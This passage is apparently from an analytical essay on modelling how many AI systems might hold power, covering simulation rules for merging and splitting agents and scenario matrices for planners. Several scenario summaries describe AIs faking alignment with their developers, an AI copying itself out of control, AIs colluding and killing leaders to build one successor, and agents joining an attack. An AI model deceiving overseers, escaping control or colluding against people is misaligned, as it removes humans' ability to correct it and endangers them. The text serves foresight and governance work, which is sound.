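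If each agent splits on average once every 20 months (s = 0.05) and m is still 0.1, the parameter is 1 and there is exactly one agent 58% of the time.

| Splitting rate per agent, per month | One agent | Two agents | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In the second row, a single agent lasts 20 months on average before splitting, and about 14 months pass before there is one agent again. This cycle never ends, so "unipolar end state" can only mean that one agent is in charge for a certain share of the time. The starting number of agents does not affect the long-run shares.

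The share of runs reported as unipolar depends heavily on the stopping rule. A world that starts with ten agents first reaches one agent after about 24 months on average, somewhat later than without splitting. With the same rules for the world, a modeller who stops each run when it first reaches one agent will report that 100% of runs ended unipolar, while one who stops at a fixed date many years later will report about 58%.

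New entrants can have a similar effect without any splitting. If one new AI appears every 20 months on average, regardless of how many already exist, a single agent is in charge 63% of the time. A winner that wanted to remain the only agent would have to prevent both splitting and new entrants.

### Populations of language-model agents

The rules above are written by hand, but recent simulations often use language models as the agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that agents in classic simulations exchange abstract information and know nothing about the world beyond their rules, while language-model agents communicate in ordinary language and have extensive background knowledge. The survey also describes some recent simulations as so open-ended that researchers observe them almost as an ethnographer would observe a village.

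In some of these simulations, the population changes during the run. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s in which agents gather food from a grid. Agents could reproduce once they had 150 units of energy, and they could die. When resources were abundant, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the threshold, but some saved much more energy first, although all started under identical conditions.

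The experiment shows that a modeller can set only the energy threshold for copying and let each agent decide when to copy itself. We can learn little about polarity from it, because food was abundant and the agents had little reason to compete. Reproduction and death are also the easiest of the six events to simulate. There seems to be no published simulation in which rival AIs can enter, merge, split and eliminate each other, so modellers still have to assume the long-run balance between these events.

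A modeller could let language-model agents negotiate mergers and see which mergers they accept. But the agents were presumably trained on many accounts of monopolies, empires and AI takeovers, and might merge or betray each other because that usually happens in such accounts. The assumption about merging would then come from the training data, where it is much harder to inspect than a rule in a program. Running the same simulation with several different models, and once with hand-written rules, would at least show how much the result depends on that assumption.

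### Results that come from the merging rule

Pepinsky's main objection to simulations is especially strong against simulated mergers. He argues that data from a simulation necessarily reflect the theory behind it, so they cannot test that theory. Engineers can simulate air flowing over a wing because physicists know how air behaves, but scholars of world politics do not even agree on who the relevant actors are, and nobody has yet observed how powerful AIs combine.

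Cederman acknowledges one instance of this. His 2001 model has no secession, and he writes that its first phase "requires precise tuning in order to generate multi-polar systems". Without that tuning, too few states would have survived for him to study their wars. The fall from 900 states to six is therefore weak evidence that real powers consolidate. The model is better evidence about comparisons, such as whether conquest spreads further after a large innovation than after a small one, because every run has the same bias towards consolidation.

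Merging rules that look equally reasonable can give very different results. The table compares three rules that all produce a merger every ten months on average when two agents are left.

| Merging rule | Average months from 10 agents to one | Average months from 100 agents to one |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair merges at 0.1 a month | 18 | 20 |
| Each agent starts a merger at 0.05 a month | 39 | 84 |
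| One merger somewhere every ten months | 90 | 990 |

The starting number of agents hardly matters under the pair rule but is decisive under the last rule. The pair rule is implausible for large populations. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so the first merger would come after about an hour and a half on average. With monthly steps, the rule would require 495 mergers in the first step, when only 99 are possible. The pair rule suits a few powerful AIs that are all in contact, but a population of thousands needs a rule that accounts for how many others each agent can deal with.

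A modeller can check how much a result depends on each rule by removing the rules one at a time. *The Emergence of Parties*, a simulation of how political parties form, uses five simple rules about coalitions and policy platforms, and compares the results when rules are modified or omitted. For AIs, the modeller could run the same simulation without merging, then without splitting, then without elimination. If the simulation ends with one agent only when merging is allowed, that result depends on the merging rule, and the modeller should say so.

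Smaller technical choices can have the same effect. Lazer noticed that each state's resources in Cederman's model are the sum of independent random amounts from its squares, so large states have steadier resources than small ones. Two large predators would therefore coexist more stably than two small ones, for a purely statistical reason. A simulation of AIs could easily have the same flaw. If the output of each of a thousand copies varies independently by 10%, the total varies by only about 0.3%. But copies of one model share defects. If their outputs all vary together, the total varies by the full 10%, and a bloc that looked very stable could suddenly lose its lead.

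### Starting numbers and the number of runs

Starting conditions also need testing. *Fortune Favours the Bold* varied the initial number of states (10, 50 or 100) along with three grid sizes, worlds with and without edges, three settings for how decisive conflicts are and three for how much states differ in confidence. It ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times, for 8,100 runs in all. Overconfident states did best in every combination, as long as wars used up fairly few resources, and most runs ended with one state. Cederman's 2001 paper made a similar check with a 45 by 45 grid, which more than doubled the number of starting states, and the pattern of war sizes held.

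According to *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, most earlier work on how large polities form, including Cederman's book, used only a small number of runs. Axelrod's model produced one major collapse in five runs. On that evidence alone, the true chance of a collapse could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Estimating a share like the 58% above to within five percentage points takes about 375 independent runs.

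Computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at five runs. Each of Axelrod's runs took 23 seconds on an early-1990s Macintosh, so a thousand would have taken under seven hours. He also published the program, and his notes explain that users change the inputs by editing the constants at the top. Simulations with language models are much more expensive, which makes it tempting to draw conclusions from a few striking runs.

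Patterns in an agent-based simulation can depend on every agent following its rule exactly. Lazer recounts that Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life research, once tried to have a hundred students act out the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid switches on or off according to its neighbours. Somebody always made a mistake, so the patterns never formed, and he gave up after almost an hour. A modeller can test for this fragility by adding a small chance that each agent misapplies its rule. If the number of surviving AIs then changes drastically, the result depends on agents following their rules more precisely than real systems are likely to.

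### Nothing to calibrate against

Models of ancient states can be compared with the historical record. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated large agrarian states and nomadic confederations in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. His states expand, conquer one another and occasionally collapse. Even with three thousand years of evidence, he had to add several regional advances in military and agricultural technology at specific times before the model reproduced the record accurately.

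There is no such record for AIs. The closest thing is the logs from the July 2026 incident, which show how hundreds of agents joined an attack over a few days. Those logs could inform a rule for joining a coalition, but the agents came from one developer, ran in an evaluation and had no territory or income to defend. The logs don't show how often AIs merge permanently, or how soon a winner's copies would come into conflict with each other.

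Even without data, a modeller can find the threshold at which the answer changes. In the small model above, one agent is in charge more than half of the time as long as the splitting rate is below about 63% of the merger rate. With a merger rate of 0.1 a month, the threshold is one split per agent every 16 months. Two experts whose estimates of both rates differ by a factor of three may still be on the same side of the threshold, in which case they agree on whether one agent is usually in charge. If they are on opposite sides, it would be useful to ask them how long a dominant AI could keep its copies from pursuing separate aims.

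## Showing changes in polarity in a scenario matrix

Planners often have neither the probabilities that a crux map needs nor rules they would trust in a simulation. A scenario matrix needs neither, but an ordinary one has no time axis, so a scenario in which polarity changes does not fit in a single cell.

### How to build a two-axis matrix

A planner usually starts by listing uncertainties that could change the decision, then picks two important ones that don't determine each other. The planner chooses two contrasting values for each and crosses them to get four cells. If the uncertainties are speed of AI progress (gradual or fast) and polarity (one AI or several), one cell combines fast progress with one AI and another combines fast progress with several. The planner then writes a short narrative for each cell. A policy is robust if it works in all four cells, rather than depending on one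 of them coming true.

If the polarity axis has no date, two planners could put the invented forty-thousand-agent scenario in different cells and both be right.

The polarity axis needs only one date because polarity is a state, but speed is a rate and needs a start date and an end date. If the speed axis covers 2026–2028 and the polarity axis refers to 2035, fast progress may be one of the causes of the later polarity. The axes are then not independent, and some cells will be much less plausible than others.

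The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from the UK's Government Office for Science avoids part of this problem. Its five scenarios all run to 2030, and it treats ownership of the most advanced models as a separate uncertainty from their capabilities.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios, each with two endings, on a chart in *Advanced AI*. The vertical axis shows the speed of AI progress, and the horizontal axis shows how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. They say that the dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that the positions are approximate.

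In "The Plateau", developers run short of good training data and AI remains useful but limited. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate the market. In "Diplomacy", an AI copies itself out of its developer's control, which frightens governments into cooperating. In "Arms Race", the United States and China back secret projects, and in "Take-off", AIs take over their own development.

The two axes simplify a more detailed method. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and later revised these into the five scenarios.

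Three of the nine questions directly concern concentration: whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether the weights of a very large model are public. None covers how many AI systems hold power. The answers record whether something happened, but not when. A developer that led by eighteen months and then fell behind would get the same "yes" as one that stayed ahead.

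The chart gives no date, which matters because the stories cover different periods. "Hot War", one of the Arms Race endings, stops in about August 2028, while the epilogue of "Loss of Control", one of the Take-off endings, runs to 2196. August 2028 is therefore the latest date that all ten endings cover. But Diplomacy and Take-off have not yet branched by then, so a chart for that date could show only eight different stories. A chart for the end of 2032 could show only three, because the other seven endings would have stopped.

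"Concentrated" is vague even when a story gives figures. In Big AI, three companies control roughly 85% of the market for advanced AI by mid-2027. If their shares are equal, the effective number of developers is about 4. If one company has 65% and the other two have 10% each, it is about 2.2.

We can tell whether an ending moves a scenario along the concentration axis by comparing that ending with the situation just before the two endings diverge. Four of the ten endings do so in some way, and Loss of Control changes only the number of AIs.

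| Ending | Developers or states | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Mayhem (The Plateau) | Spread out as anyone can download an uncensored model, then partly concentrate after governments ban such releases | Many agents, none decisive |
| Silicon Blackmail (Big AI) | Three companies begin to act together against governments | Many agents, working for the companies |
| Licensed Utopia (Diplomacy) | Narrow to the few companies that obtain a licence | Under human control |
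| Multipolar World (Arms Race) | Rise from two powers to three as the EU gains advanced AI of its own | Under human control |
| Loss of Control (Take-off) | No merger | Several AIs build one successor, which replaces them |

The other five endings show no clear change in polarity, although some of these codings are debatable. In "A Bright Winter", for example, many start-ups fail, but new ones appear and open-source tools remain widely available. "Silicon Blackmail" is also hard to code, because its three cooperating companies are neither one dominant actor nor several competing ones.

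The same ending can change position in the matrix in one edition but not in another. In the document by Özcan and colleagues, no competitor seriously threatens the three American companies of Big AI. In the online version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the ending "The agent economy" includes a European company, NimbusAI, whose model rivals the best American systems at most popular tasks. This makes development less concentrated, so a coder should record which edition a position refers to.

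### Mistaking developers for AI systems

Loss of Control shows what can go wrong when a planner reads an axis about developers as one about AIs. In this scenario, several American and Chinese companies have superintelligent models by 2030, which places it towards the decentralised end of the chart. A planner who takes "decentralised" to mean that several AIs will hold power could wrongly conclude that nobody needs to prepare for rule by a single AI.

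In the story, most of the advanced AIs have only pretended to share their developers' goals, and their real goals differ. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders, and the new leaders all promote policies that suit the AIs. After months of secret negotiation, the AIs agree to build a successor, Descendent, that will pursue a weighted compromise between their goals. They take six weeks to work out how to make it faithful to that compromise, and four months later it is reshaping the world. Several AIs have become one, although the companies never merged and no AI defeated the others.

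A competition authority could make a similar mistake by breaking up a dominant company to prevent rule by a single AI. The breakup would add a developer, but in this story, competition between developers does nothing to stop their AIs from reaching an agreement.

Other work on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also counts states or developers. A 2025 RAND report explores how eight long-run geopolitical outcomes depend on whether AGI development is centralised or decentralised. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development may strengthen the United States while others trail. The names refer to a bipolar and a unipolar period in relations between states. Neither name indicates the polarity of the AIs, because the United States could lead the world with one AI or with ten thousand AIs from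 six companies.

In a third RAND scenario, "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. This outcome has no obvious place on the axis from centralised to decentralised, so a matrix that includes such futures needs a separate category for them.

The most recent studies also use countries as the unit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between two main actors, the United States and China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could affect competition between the same two countries. Two is a sensible number for a study of diplomacy, but using it as the number of AI centres would assume that each country has exactly one AI, or a group of AIs that fully share a goal.

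Putting the unit and the date in the axis label prevents most of this confusion. "Developers with a leading model at the end of 2028" is clumsier than "concentration", but it makes clear that the axis doesn't count AIs. If the planner needs counts of both developers and AIs, two charts are clearer than one.

### Three ways to draw the change

Loss of Control is a good scenario for comparing ways to draw a change because both its speed and its number of AIs change. For speed, we can use the Centre's threshold for automated AI research, which is met once AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. In the scenario, overall progress is only about 1.5 times faster in 2026, but the leading companies reach triple speed in 2027.

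The simplest method is to keep one grid and draw arrows between its cells.

| | Several AIs | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 2027 to early 2032 → | Later in 2032 onwards |
| Gradual progress | Mid-2025 to 2026 ↑ | |

The path starts at the bottom left, goes up when research speeds up, and goes right when Descendent replaces its predecessors. The arrows are easy to read for three or four scenarios, but with all ten endings on one grid they would overlap, and several would start in the same cell. They also need dates beside them, because an arrow could represent six weeks or thirty years.

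The planner can instead draw a separate matrix for each moment. In this table, each column after the first is one matrix, with its four cells stacked.

| Cell | Start (mid-2025) | Decisive moment (2030 to early 2032) | End state (after 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, several AIs | Loss of Control | | |
| Gradual, one AI | | | |
| Fast, several AIs | | Loss of Control | |
| Fast, one AI | | | Loss of Control |

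The decisive moment is given as an interval because the story doesn't specify when people could last have reversed course. By 2030 they mostly approve whatever the AIs recommend, and by early 2032 it is too late. The cell is the same at both ends of the interval, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the drawing.

Separate matrices are better than arrows for checking a whole set of scenarios. If the other nine endings were added, an empty cell in the middle column would show a decisive moment that no story covers. A scenario that stops early would be missing from the last column, which is less misleading than leaving its last known position on a single chart. However, readers have to find a scenario in three places to follow its path.

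A table of transition probabilities shows how likely each change is. The Centre decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios, so the figures here are invented. They assume fast progress and several AIs at the start.

| From | To several AIs | To one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several at the start | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Several at the decisive moment | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One at the decisive moment | 0.1 | 0.9 |

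The path of Loss of Control, with several AIs at the decisive moment and one at the end, has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The path on which one AI takes over and stays in charge has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The total chance of ending with one AI is therefore 0.55, but in about half of those cases people would have faced several AIs when they lost control. A planner who saw only the total might prepare for a single attacker.

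Of the three methods, only this one lets a planner weigh one path against another, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and gradual progress would need a separate table. The method also leaves out most of the detail about how a change happens. For example, an AI destroying its rivals and a group of AIs agreeing on a successor both appear as a move from several AIs to one.

For most planning, I would not start with probabilities.

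Arrows are enough to explain a few scenarios, but separate matrices are better for finding gaps in a larger set. Estimating transition probabilities is worth the effort when a decision depends on how likely each path is.

### Sixteen cells, and how to cut them

A matrix with two speeds and two polarities has four cells. Recording polarity at the start, the decisive moment and the end state, instead of only once, increases that to 2 × 2³, or 16. With all three usual configurations instead of two, there are 2 × 3³, or 54. If the planner also records whether there are one or several developers at each moment, the 16 cells become 128.

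Sixteen stories are too many to write or read carefully, so the planner has to cut some cells. The easiest to remove are those that contradict known facts. Several developers already have AIs of broadly similar capability, so the planner can remove the eight cells that start with one AI.

Which cells to merge next depends on the decision. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. A cap on the share of the world's computing power that any project may use would make it harder for a single AI to pull ahead, but would take three years to negotiate. Monitoring communication between different developers' AIs could reveal collusion and could start immediately. Both measures have to work before humans lose control, so the end state can't affect the choice, and the eight remaining cells merge into four. If progress is fast, the cap would take effect too late, so monitoring is the better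 choice however many AIs there are.

| Progress | AIs at the decisive moment | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One or several | Monitoring |
| Gradual | Several | Monitoring |
| Gradual | One | Cap on computing power |

The government now needs only two scenarios, one in which progress is gradual and a single AI pulls ahead, and one that covers every other case. It can focus on whether the first is likely enough to justify the cap.

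The matrix would need different cells for a foundation deciding whether to fund research that would make some developers' AIs care about people, even if others remain indifferent. In Loss of Control, a handful of AIs still have a lot of empathy for humanity, so the compromise spares a network of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. If one AI had defeated all the others, the research would have helped only if that AI was among the caring ones. Both paths end with a single AI, but the foundation needs a separate cell for each.

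Cutting cells because they seem implausible is riskier, since the result depends on what the planner already believes. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, and that rule alone excludes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy than scenarios with misuse. A planner should record the reason for each cut, because new evidence could overturn a judgement about plausibility, and a cell left out as irrelevant could matter for a later decision.

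The Centre's team first assumed that an escalating AI race between states would lead to acute conflict. Some of the experts it consulted argued that the rivals might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, and this became the Multipolar World ending.

### Sorting only by the final arrangement

Some schemes avoid the extra cells by classifying only the final arrangement. Takahashi's categories of singleton, multipolar scenario and ecosystem are often used this way. Inoue's 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, combines them with Aristotle's question of whether rulers govern for the common benefit or their own.

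| Final arrangement | For the common benefit | For the rulers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Polity (good rule by the many) | Mob rule |

Inoue thinks that competition would push a multipolar world towards oligarchy, and that lasting cooperation for the common good is possible but highly improbable. The ecosystem seems most promising to Inoue, because AIs that depend on each other and on people would have a reason to keep the whole network stable.

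This kind of matrix can help people decide which long-run future to aim for, which is the purpose end-state labels serve best. It also shows what each future would depend on. With a singleton, almost everything depends on one agent's goals. In a multipolar world, much depends on whether rivals can make and enforce treaties. In an ecosystem, much depends on whether collective decisions work.

It is much less useful for choosing measures against a takeover, because it does not show how many AIs people would have to stop or when. The rows also count different things. Inoue's singleton can be an AI or the organisation that controls it, the powers in the multipolar scenario are actors such as states and companies, and the ecosystem includes AIs, people and companies. A company that has the only superintelligent models and runs ten thousand AIs with different goals could be a singleton by one count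 and part of an ecosystem by another.

Inoue says an ecosystem could decline into mob rule if its members grab short-term gains, exhaust shared resources or spread errors through the network. This changes whom the arrangement benefits but not the number of rulers. The classification comes from Book III of Aristotle's *Politics*, but in Book V he also described how one kind of government turns into another. For example, an oligarchy at war hands its mercenaries to a single commander, who then makes himself tyrant. Several AIs that set up one system to enforce their agreements would be taking a similar risk.

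An AI has a reason to protect the ecosystem only while it needs what the other AIs provide, so the ecosystem's stability may not last. If an AI learned to make its own chips and generate its own power, it could do without the others, and the ecosystem might become a singleton. Anyone who hopes for a lasting ecosystem therefore has to keep checking which AIs could manage alone, and a matrix with a single entry for the final arrangement has no place to record the results.
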